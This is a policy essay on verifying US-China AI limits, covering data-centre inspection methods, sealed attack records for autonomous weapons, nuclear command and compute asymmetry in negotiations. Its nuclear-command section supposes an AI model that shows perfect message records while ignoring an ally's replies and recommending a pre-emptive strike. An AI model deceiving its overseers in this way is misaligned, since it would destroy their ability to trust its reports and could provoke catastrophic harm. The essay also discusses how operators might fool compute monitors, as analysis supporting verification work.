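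Good chip tracking would make the search for hidden chips less urgent, because a state's hidden stock could no longer grow. Inspectors would need only one thorough search at the start. But if algorithms keep improving, any chips they missed will be able to train a more capable model each year.

### Six ways to check a declared data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks for large data centres. An operator would declare what its chips had done, and inspectors would confirm that the declaration was true, that the work was legal and that the chips had done nothing else. In a full version, each layer could also help find undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues designed the layers to be largely independent, so a cheat who defeats one must still get past the others.

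**Features inside the chip.** Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software. That software can then sign a certificate showing which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector run an agreed test on a model without seeing its weights. Nvidia, Huawei and other designers have built or announced versions of it, and the UK AI Security Institute used one in a pilot with Anthropic.

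These features give inspectors the most direct view of a chip's work, but a hostile government could probably defeat current versions. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 Intel counted 55 flaws in such security features, including both its own and AMD's. Engineers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. China would also have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

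**Taps on the network.** Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange data. A separate device could record samples of this traffic to compare with the declared work. Inspectors can add such devices to existing data centres, but manufacturers would have to redesign the hardware for the devices to tap every link between chips.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a simpler version that taps only the cables into and out of the data centre. Their gateway turns each piece of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the original, and sends only the fingerprints to the inspectors. The operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick fingerprints at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If a share *f* of the records is false,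 the chance that *k* checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If one record in every 1,000 is false, inspectors who check 3,200 records have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles. The gateway is meant to stop the operator from sending a secretly trained model out over the cables unnoticed. It cannot stop the training inside the building, and guards would have to stop anyone from carrying the model out.

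A chip draws current in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it runs one. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp put a sensor on the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software separated training from other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to it. When they disguised the training in four ways, an improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the chip's own readings, which require no extra equipment, but Gargiulo and Kulp warn that an operator can falsify them.

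In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. It records a chip's supply current during permitted work and later flags any current that looks different. On one H200, it flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples that contained training, including disguised training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden bouts of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But if the operator corrupts the original recording, the monitor can miss training with no sign that anything is wrong.

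A data centre would be a much harder test than one chip running a small model. If every chip raised false alarms at that rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, since a large training run should trigger alarms on many chips at once, but they would have to show that this works in a real data centre.

Sensors may show that a chip was training a model, but not which model or what data it used. To check this, inspectors can rerun a randomly chosen part of the declared training and see whether they get approximately the declared result. The operator gives them its code, its data and some intermediate results to do so. An operator might submit results it never computed, so Baker and colleagues add further tests to catch this.

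The computation has to be repeated on computers that both sides trust, because the code and weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspectors supply and run the computers, while the operator controls what information leaves the room, ideally only a verdict.

**People.** The last three layers are whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence agencies. All three have long histories in other fields and need little new technology. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, so a secret project of that size would depend on many people staying silent. Regular in-person meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to stop employees from reporting a violation.

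A government could still use a small, carefully chosen team and watch it closely. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret military project would take an enormous risk, whatever protection the treaty offered. As AI does more of the research, projects will also need fewer people, so fewer could talk. But human sources can reveal attempts to defeat the technical checks, because someone has to tamper with the chips or falsify the records.

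### How much may go unaccounted for

To combine these methods, inspectors would estimate how much computation a site could have done, subtract the work they had confirmed, and check whether the remainder was large enough for a forbidden training run. Baker and colleagues say that sensors and taps outside the chip will leave some margin of error, so these methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared work.

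Even a small gap in inspectors' accounts matters at the largest sites. If inspectors could account for 99 percent of the computing power at Meta's Prometheus site, the other 1 percent would equal 7,600 H100s, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in under four days or 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about ten years. The lower ceiling would therefore require nearly perfect accounts of every large data centre and a way to find small hidden ones.

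Inspectors would have less accounting to do if they made some training physically impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Chips in different groups could not exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together, but each group could still answer users' questions in text. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising options if governments need an agreement soon.

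Splitting chips into groups of 128 H100s joined by slow links would not be enough to enforce the strictest ceiling, 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because a single group could reach it in about seven and a half months. Inspectors would have to require smaller groups or also check the work the chips do. The groups would be more than small enough for a ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which one group would need about 600 years to reach. The slow links might also block useful work on images and video, which requires much more data than text.

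### What is ready

Most of the estimates below come from Scher and Thiergart, who counted from November 2024 and assumed strong support from governments.

| Method | State of development | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register, with inspectors to count chips | Needs access but little new technology | Under a year |
| Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a site | Uses existing fences and cameras | Under two years |
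| Whistleblowers and interviews | Established in other fields | Little preparation |
| Gateway that fingerprints traffic | Design | A few months for a demonstration device |
| Power sensors | Laboratory tests on single chips | No estimate |
| Repeating declared work | Published methods, but needs computers both sides trust | No estimate |
| Sealed monitoring device next to each chip | Design | One to two years, then about a year to produce and install |
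| Chips that report their location | Simple to add, hard to secure | Two to four years |
| Chips secure enough to report on their own work | Weaker versions exist | Three to five years |

These estimates depend on someone doing the work. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no attention. One funder granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on sealed monitoring devices, a small fraction of what a single frontier developer spends on compute. The experiments of 2026 are real progress, but in late November *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) still said that the available methods "vary in maturity" and called for more research and testing.

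Governments that want an agreement before the verification technology is ready can give inspectors physical access instead. Inspectors can count chips by hand, live near the site and watch the cables, and as a last resort confirm that the operator has cut the power. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten consider a known data centre controllable whether or not the more advanced methods succeed. However, they assess only what is technically possible, and a government that would accept a sealed sensor might well refuse a resident team of foreign inspectors.

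### When more proof means more spying

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not figures that came from an instrument. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

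Daley fears that negotiations over AI could get stuck in a loop. A government worries that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts what they can see. This leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents of the agreement use to demand stronger proof. Inspectors then need more access, which increases the fear of spying. Coe and Vaynman describe the underlying conflict between proving compliance and exposing secrets, and Daley adds that trying to fix one part of the problem can make another worse.

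AI could speed up the loop, because better software can find more in the same data. A log of when chips were busy might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite pictures and job advertisements, it might show when the next model will be ready. Before handing over records, a government also has to consider what a rival's future software could find in them.

Harack (2026) is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues shows how this might work, since inspectors would receive fingerprints instead of data and the operator could check every fingerprint. But the inspectors would probably still learn something about how busy the site was, and they would eventually need to examine some of the data in the secure facility.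 Tools like this can reduce what a rival learns, but it is hard to see how they could keep everything secret.

Daley proposes several ways to slow the loop:

- Engineers should design each check so that it answers only the agreed question, and the inspected side should be able to see what inspectors collected and kept.
- Experts whom both sides trust should test claims about possible cheating and publish their conclusions and the remaining uncertainty, but keep the methods secret.
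- American and Chinese specialists should start joint tests before their governments take firm positions. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, so work on AI would have to move in much shorter cycles.
- Inspectors should be able to detect a forbidden run before the model is finished and demand a quick explanation, with penalties that increase in stages.

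The testing panel is probably the most useful of these, because opponents would find it harder to treat every imaginable trick as proof that an agreement cannot work. It would not help if the governments distrusted the panel. Daley expects these measures only to slow the loop.

He also considers a less demanding agreement than a ceiling, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but could make the runs as large as they liked. This should be easier to accept, because a government that failed to detect some cheating would miss a warning but would not have held back its own AI in the meantime. A higher ceiling would also help, because inspectors could tolerate more unexplained computing.

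### Military and intelligence data centres

Proving compliance conflicts most with secrecy where armed forces use the chips. Daley notes that a single cluster may serve scientists, paying customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. An inspector who measured how many chips it had and how busy they were could learn how quickly the state could mobilise computing power in a war. At a purely military site, a sudden jump in electricity use might reveal that an operation was about to begin.

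Disclosing the locations of data centres is a smaller problem. A government might fear that a rival would use the list to choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Satellites can already find the largest data centres.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body use different checks at sites that are sensitive for national security. The treaty's fallback is to switch off chips that inspectors cannot check, but this would be very hard to apply at such sites. A military is very unlikely to shut down a missile-warning system because a foreign inspector is unsure what else it is doing.

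Slow links between groups of chips might suit some military sites better, since inspectors would not have to see any code. But armed forces use AI to search drone footage and satellite images, and links too slow for anything but text could stop that work. If negotiators allowed faster links for video, they would also make it easier to train a model across several groups of chips.

Another possibility is to require armed forces to train large models only in declared civilian data centres and to use their own sites to run the finished models. Inspectors at a military site would then mainly need to count the chips. But the armed forces would have to do their most sensitive training where inspectors could monitor it, which both governments would probably oppose.

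Exempting military bases from inspection would not keep inspectors away from all military work, because companies run some of it in their own data centres. If a government could refuse entry to any site with classified work, it could close a commercial data centre to inspectors by moving a little of that work there. It could instead keep all classified work in separate buildings, but its rival would then know which buildings to watch.

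## Can limits on military use be verified?

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they have much less to measure when the rule is that a person must decide on every attack. A drone's software determines whether it waits for an operator's order or chooses its own targets, and its owner can change that software after the inspectors leave. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, concluded that inspectors could not realistically prove that a weapon has no autonomous mode. Human control is also hard to see from outside, because an officer presses the same button whether they studied the image for a minute or barely looked at it.

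An episode in Ukraine suggests how long a violation could stay hidden. In mid-2024, a Ukrainian company reportedly sent ten drones to find and attack Russian troops near Bakhmut on their own. The drones had no data link, so people later flew other drones over the area and counted "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware. In early 2025, months after the test, CSIS saw no full autonomy at the front. The test became public only in June 2026, when the drones' maker talked about it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated it as unconfirmed in August. No treaty forbade the test, but if one had, the violation would have gone unnoticed for about two years.

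### An operator at a console

Suppose an inspector visits an air base and finds an armed drone, a control console and a trained operator. The base commander says that a person decides on every attack. To confirm this for one particular attack, the inspector would need to know:

- whether the drone could have fired without a command from any console
- whether this console was connected to it at the time
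- whether the operator marked one vehicle or approved a whole group
- whether the operator saw the camera image or only a label such as "tank"
- how long the operator had, and how many other drones needed attention
- whether the operator could refuse, and how often operators did

The visit does not settle any of these questions, and some involve terms that are hard even to define. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the Pentagon's 2012 directive relied on a human operator "selecting" the target but did not explain what that meant. It could mean moving a cursor onto a vehicle, or just saying "go" when the software offered a single group. Time also matters, because an operator whose ten drones each propose one target a minute has six seconds per target.

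Proof that a person approved a strike also does little to show whether the information behind it was accurate. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. According to a Military Times investigation cited in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), the likely cause was that the Maven system had used old data that still listed the school as a military compound. A recording of an officer approving that target would not have revealed the outdated entry.

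Gubrud and Altmann would set a much stricter standard. A commander could fire only if they had enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. This would give the inspector something definite to look for, but few armies would accept it because it would forbid much of what they now do with programs like Maven.

### Sealed records of each attack

Since nobody can rule out an autonomous mode in advance, Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes a later version, which works like this:

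1. The console records what the operator saw and did, including a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records who the operator and the responsible commander were.
2. Software turns the recording into a hash, the same kind of fingerprint that a data-centre gateway could use. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software all parties know, stores the hash with the time.
3. The console sends this identifier to another glass box on the drone, which logs when the weapon fired. If the console's time is earlier and the drone holds the identifier, the two were connected.
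4. Inspectors regularly collect the identifiers. The state keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, when the recordings no longer matter to the fighting, inspectors ask for some of them and recompute the hashes. If anyone has changed a recording, its hash will not match.

Inspectors could check a random sample of attacks. If one attack in 50 lacked a valid recording, a sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such attack. Inspectors could also check attacks that look suspicious, for instance because a force reacted faster than people can or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could have steered.

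The hashes reveal nothing about an attack. Their timestamps are more sensitive because they would show how often each console was used to fire. An opened recording shows far more, including the quality of the cameras and possibly a war crime. Altmann expects states to give inspectors the recordings to demonstrate compliance, but a government has the most reason to withhold the recordings that inspectors most want to see.

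A matching hash proves only that nobody changed the recording after the console sealed it. A recording of an operator approving everything the software proposed could look much like a recording of an operator making real decisions. An army could also use weapons it never registered. The drones near Bakhmut had no link to a console, so there would have been no recording to request. However, any wreckage found without a glass box would be evidence of a violation.

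Each side would also have to trust the glass boxes, and nuclear inspectors have not fully solved this problem for their own instruments. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that New START allowed only simple neutron counters. Inspectors confirmed that the counters reacted to a test source but did little to check the counters' software for tampering.

Limits are hardest to verify for cheap drones. Altmann expects the equipment to cost a negligible amount compared with the weapons, which is plausible for large aircraft. But Ukraine alone expected to make ten million drones in 2026, and inspectors could visit only a tiny share of them. Altmann would have drones that explode on their targets send their data to the console just before the attack. But jamming has often cut the link by then, which is why armies want last-mile targeting. The record would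 then show the pilot's click but not whether the drone later switched to another target.

The scheme could be useful even without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm that a recording is genuine. Suppose an uncrewed boat fires on a rival's patrol boat and its owner calls this a malfunction. Fujimoto and Benz warn that governments may be unable to explain such failures convincingly or promise that they won't recur, which makes a crisis harder to calm. A sealed recording could support the claim that nobody at the console ordered the shot, though it wouldn't explain the fault.

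### Other ways to check

Each of the other main proposals would catch a different kind of violation, and most would expose something to a rival.

| Proposal | What it would catch | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on range, payload or numbers | Weapons that are too large or too numerous | The size and make-up of the force |
| Software inspection | An autonomous mode present during the visit | How the weapon finds targets, and so how to fool it |
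| Shared test standards | Unreliable weapons and confusing consoles | Conditions in which a weapon fails, if states share results |
| National weapons reviews | Weapons that a state's own reviewers reject | Nothing, unless the state publishes them |
| Wreckage and battlefield data | Some autonomous attacks, after they happen | The investigators' sensors and intelligence sources |

Limits on visible features have the best precedent. Lamberth and Scharre note that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to check. Inspectors can likewise see a drone's bomb bay or the attachment points under its wings. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest rule to verify, but about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon. A cap on the number of drones would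 not keep any of them under human control, but it would limit what a country gains by cheating, since an illegal software update matters less in a fleet of 500 long-range drones than in one of 50,000.

To stop a state from changing its software after an inspection, Lamberth and Scharre suggest a device that continuously watches for changes. But they warn that an army that installed an innocent improvement just before a war would set off an alarm, which its rival might take as proof of cheating. States could instead build the approved code into the hardware, but faults would then be much harder to fix during a war.

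Shared tests would mainly help governments that want to comply. The ICRC has urged states to keep draft provisions that call for realistic, varied testing and for weapons whose workings people can trace and explain. In June 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, published a compendium of scenarios for the legal, operational and technical analysis of autonomous weapons. States could run the same scenarios at home and compare their methods without disclosing their results. But the main military powers may not take part. China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign February's declaration on military AI, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

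National reviewers can examine secret code that no foreigner would see. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes how they can demand changes to a weapon before approving it, or require special training and rules for its use. Such a review is probably the best protection inside an army that takes the rule seriously, but a rival cannot tell a strict review from a formality.

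A drone's wreckage gives outsiders evidence that its owner did not choose to share. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn 2025) explains what investigators can infer from it. If the drone has no means of receiving remote commands, that is strong evidence that it operated autonomously, although it may only have flown to coordinates that a person entered. If it has no chip designed for AI, it probably did not choose its own target. Finding such a chip proves little, because a drone that waits for a human order may carry one too.

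Investigators can also use flight logs, reaction times and intercepted orders, but publishing an intercept reveals to the enemy that someone is listening. Armies can keep evidence from investigators by encrypting their software or making a drone destroy itself. In March 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it in that way, though he acknowledged that Turkish drones were capable of it. Three years later Altmann still wrote only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" there.

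### Nuclear command

These methods are of little use for nuclear command, because an inspector who saw enough to confirm the rule would also learn how to disable the system. Checking records after the system was used would be too late, because its first real launch order would come in a nuclear war. Outsiders can also be unaware that a system exists. The Soviet Union put its Perimeter nuclear command system into service in the mid-1980s, but the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s.

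Outsiders also know little about how AI is used in nuclear command today. The 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) describes growing uncertainty about AI's role there, according to The News (2026). Analysts believe that AI does only supporting work, such as maintenance and monitoring, but they are judging from outside. The line between nuclear and conventional command is also becoming harder to draw. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's strategy for connecting the sensors and commanders of all its forces also covers nuclear command. An inspector checking the nuclear part would have to examine much of the conventional network as well.

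Even a system's owner might struggle to check it. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a model that displays perfect records of authentication and of messages exchanged with an ally, but ignores the ally's answers and recommends a pre-emptive strike. Nobody has reported such a case, and a simple program that only relays orders could not do this. The example is still a good reason to keep general-purpose models out of any step that a government promises to control.

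Rivals therefore have to rely on declared procedures, meetings between experts and each other's self-interest. A government could publish which steps it forbids software to take and how many people must confirm an order. Specialists could discuss past false alarms and how they test warning systems, without naming sites or codes. None of this would prove compliance, but a government would find it harder to keep up a false account through years of detailed meetings than in a one-sentence pledge. Governments have much more self-interest in keeping a promise to limit AI's role in launch than one to limit its role in warning and advice, where some want its help.

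### Rules that nobody inspects

Supporters of use rules can reply that many such rules have worked without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann list the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Wan and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. That figure does not measure how often governments complied, and Wan and colleagues consider agreements without oversight fragile.

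According to CNAS, armies at war hold back mainly because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a bayonet with a saw-toothed edge after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill soldiers found carrying one. Those troops could recognise the bayonet at a glance, but a soldier who captures a drone crew cannot tell whether the crew or an AI chose the drone's targets.

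Fear of retaliation also works only if the war lasts long enough. Suppose that breaking a rule gives one side an advantage worth *g* a day until the enemy responds in kind on day *d*. From then until the war ends on day *T*, both sides are worse off by *c* a day than if they had kept the rule. Breaking it pays if

*g* × *d* > *c* × (*T* − *d*)

Suppose a side that breaks the rule gains 5 a day (*g*) until the enemy responds, then loses 1 a day (*c*) for the rest of the war. If the enemy responds after 20 days, the violator gains 100. In a 300-day war it then loses 280, so it does better to keep the rule. In a 60-day war it loses only 40, so it does better to break it. Secrecy also favors breaking the rule. If the enemy needs 100 days to notice and respond, the violator comes out ahead even in the 300-day war, gaining 500 and losing 200.

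In a long war of attrition like the one in Ukraine, retaliation could therefore support a rule on autonomous weapons if each side can detect violations. But retaliation offers little protection against a surprise attack in which thousands of autonomous drones destroy an enemy's aircraft and air defences within an hour. The victim might have nothing left to retaliate with by the time investigators have collected the wreckage.

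The victim could respond sooner if it kept an autonomous mode ready, much as European armies kept stocks of gas after 1925. But then both sides could break the rule within minutes, and each would have more reason to fear that the other was about to. A safer approach is to limit what a violation could achieve in the first hour. States could cap the number of long-range armed drones and keep them away from the border. A drone that flies at 150 kilometres an hour from a base 300 kilometres away takes two hours to arrive, which gives the defenders some warning if they detect the launch. Distance rules would work better for ships and large aircraft than for small drones, because an attacker can bring small drones close to their targets in lorries.

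## Would the United States and China agree, given unequal compute?

Even if inspectors can check a limit, both governments have to want it. The United States has roughly seven to fourteen times as much AI computing power as China, depending on how one counts. Setting the same limit for both countries could therefore require the United States to give up nine in ten of its chips and China to give up none.

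### How large the gap is

Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of the chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses these records to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips China made itself. 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026) reports that the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

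China's share is smaller when chips are counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. This figure leaves out smuggled chips and credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by then, about a third of the country's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the middle estimate would raise China's share to about 8 percent. An older sample of 500 machines, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), gave China a larger share.

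| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power by location, added since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Number of chips | no figure | about 18% |
| Computing power by owner, end of 2025, without smuggled chips | about 75% | just over 5% |
| Computing power in a sample of supercomputers, March 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

These figures exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The American licensing rule of November came after that forecast and should make it harder to reach. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of what China has at home, its domestic total is only about 2 million, so rented chips add substantially to its compute.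 Negotiators would have to decide whether chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count against China, Malaysia or the American firm that owns them.

### Five designs, with one side ten times larger

Suppose that one side, the leader, has 10 million H100-equivalents and the other, the follower, has 1 million. Breakout time here means how long each would need to complete a forbidden training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP if it put its whole fleet to work at 40 percent utilisation. For the leader, this is

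10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (10 million × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

The follower needs ten times as long, about 29 days.

| Design | What the leader gives up | What the follower gives up | Leader's breakout | Follower's breakout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling of 1 million chips | 9 million chips and its lead | Future growth | 29 days | 29 days |
| Both cut their chips by half | 5 million chips | 500,000 chips | 6 days | 58 days |
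| Freeze at present stocks | Future growth | Future growth and the chance to catch up | 3 days | 29 days |
| No training run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Its largest runs | Its largest runs | 3 days | 29 days |
| Advance notice of large runs | Some secrecy | Some secrecy | 3 days | 29 days |

Real fleets would take longer than these times, because no owner can easily join millions of scattered chips into one machine. A single site the size of Meta's Prometheus would need about 38 days. China's sites are smaller. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's flagship AI data centre has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so the same run would take about 14 times as long there as at Colossus 2. Better methods for training across many sites would bring both countries closer to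 the times in the table.

An equal ceiling is the best outcome for China and the worst for the United States. Raising the ceiling to 10 million chips would spare the United States any cuts, but China could then increase its stock tenfold while the United States could not add any. Negotiators could instead agree on a ratio, as in the 1922 naval treaty. But a ratio based on present chip stocks would allow China about a tenth of the American total, far less than the share Japan received under that treaty and came to resent.

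**Equal percentage cuts** preserve the leader's tenfold advantage but require it to give up ten times as many chips as the follower. They also make cheating more useful to the follower than to the leader. If each side halved its declared chips and secretly kept another 100,000, the leader would exceed its limit by 2 percent and the follower by 20 percent. The leader would therefore want much stricter inspections in the follower's country than it needed to accept at home, and the follower would suspect the inspectors of spying.

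Whether a **freeze** hurts the follower depends on what would have happened without one. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Suppose the leader's fleet would grow at that rate, to 62.5 million after two years. The follower's position would then depend on its own growth:

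| Follower's yearly growth without a deal | Follower's chips after two years | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.25 million | 28 to 1 |
| 2.5-fold | 6.25 million | 10 to 1 |
| 5-fold | 25 million | 2.5 to 1 |

A country with less compute should welcome a freeze if it expects its rival to grow from ten times its size to 28 times, since a freeze would hold the ratio at ten. It would refuse if it expected to gain on its rival, because a freeze would take away most of that gain.

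A **ceiling on single training runs** treats the two sides more evenly. If each put its whole fleet on one run for 90 days, the leader could reach about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP and the follower 3 × 10<sup>27</sup>. A ceiling of 10<sup>27</sup> would limit both to runs of the same size. The leader could still complete about 126 such runs a year to the follower's 13, and would keep ten times as many chips for experiments and for serving customers. Of the limits that would constrain both sides, this may be the easiest for them to accept. But if developers can stay at the frontier with smaller runs, as Anthropic's figures suggest, both sides may find the ceiling acceptable partly because it would restrain them so little.

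**Advance notice** would let each state keep its chips and carry out any training run it declares, but its rival would learn when a new model is coming. Daley thinks the bargain makes sense for a government that fears a hurried response to a surprise would hurt it more than secrecy would help. A leader that expected its lead to become permanent would refuse, since warning gives the other side time to respond. A follower might welcome the warning, but it would also have things to hide, such as how many of its chips were smuggled.

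### Why either side might refuse

Daley points out that some Cold War agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. Neither government has accepted anything like that for AI. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and called keeping the lead "of utmost importance". In September, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A president who believes this has little reason to accept an equal ceiling, and would probably agree to a freeze only if he thought China was about to catch up.

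China's government would have to agree to give up the growth of a chip industry it has spent heavily to build. A freeze would also make China's compute gap with the United States permanent, and the government blames that gap partly on American export controls.

One thing that could change these positions is a shared fear of losing control of AI, or of criminals using it. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials at first suspected that Anthropic's claims for its Mythos model were American hype. They later worried that American firms would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That worry gives Beijing a reason to support crisis communication and rules on misuse. It is a weaker reason for Beijing to limit its own training,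 since China may want better models to defend itself.

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said in September that they were slowing their development of AI, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

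Doubt that any lead will last might do more to help the two countries agree, and there is good reason for it. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford's finding that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by people's comparisons of their answers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that leading Chinese models were only months behind. If ten times the compute gives a lead of only months, an American government might accept advance notice, because it would be giving up little. It might instead tighten its chip controls.

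### Paying China in chips

The United States could offer China more chips in return for accepting a limit. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which opposes looser controls, calculates that 3 million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would be a very large concession, and it would also make the limit easier for China to break. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the extra chips would take the follower in the example from 1 million chips to 4 million and cut its breakout time from 29 days to 7.

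Renting China the chips in a third country would avoid some of this, since the owner could cut off access after a violation. But the Fudan researchers think China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers insecure. They report Chinese fears that the American testing required for each H200 shipment could allow tampering or hidden backdoors. Lee describes a split in Beijing between officials who want the computing power now and security hawks who would accept American chips only as a stopgap.

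How much China would want such a payment depends on how much computing power its own factories can produce. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce just under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

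Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* is less pessimistic about China. It assumes that China's share of the world's compute, measured by electricity use, will rise from about 11 to 15 percent by 2031. This measure somewhat overstates China's share, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. The Fudan researchers are also hopeful about Chinese production, noting that domestic chips made up more than 41 percent of shipments in China in 2025.

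If the Epoch AI forecast is right, China is in the first row of the growth table and would benefit from a freeze. But its behaviour suggests that it expects to do better than the forecast. If the Chinese government thought its chip industry was falling further behind, it would probably have taken more H200s when Washington offered them.

### Do export controls create leverage?

The existing chip controls should in principle give American negotiators something to offer. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that loosening the controls was among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September. The Fudan researchers call chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in AI talks.

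The 2026 record is less encouraging, because none of the published agreements traded chips for limits on AI. Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, argues that China has overused its control of rare earth supplies and the United States its control of chip supplies, and that this has done damage "without creating stable leverage".

China would probably want foreign memory and chip-making machines more than finished chips, but neither the administration nor Congress seems willing to offer them. If China's leaders conclude that the export controls will stay whatever they sign, they have no reason to sign an agreement to get them lifted.

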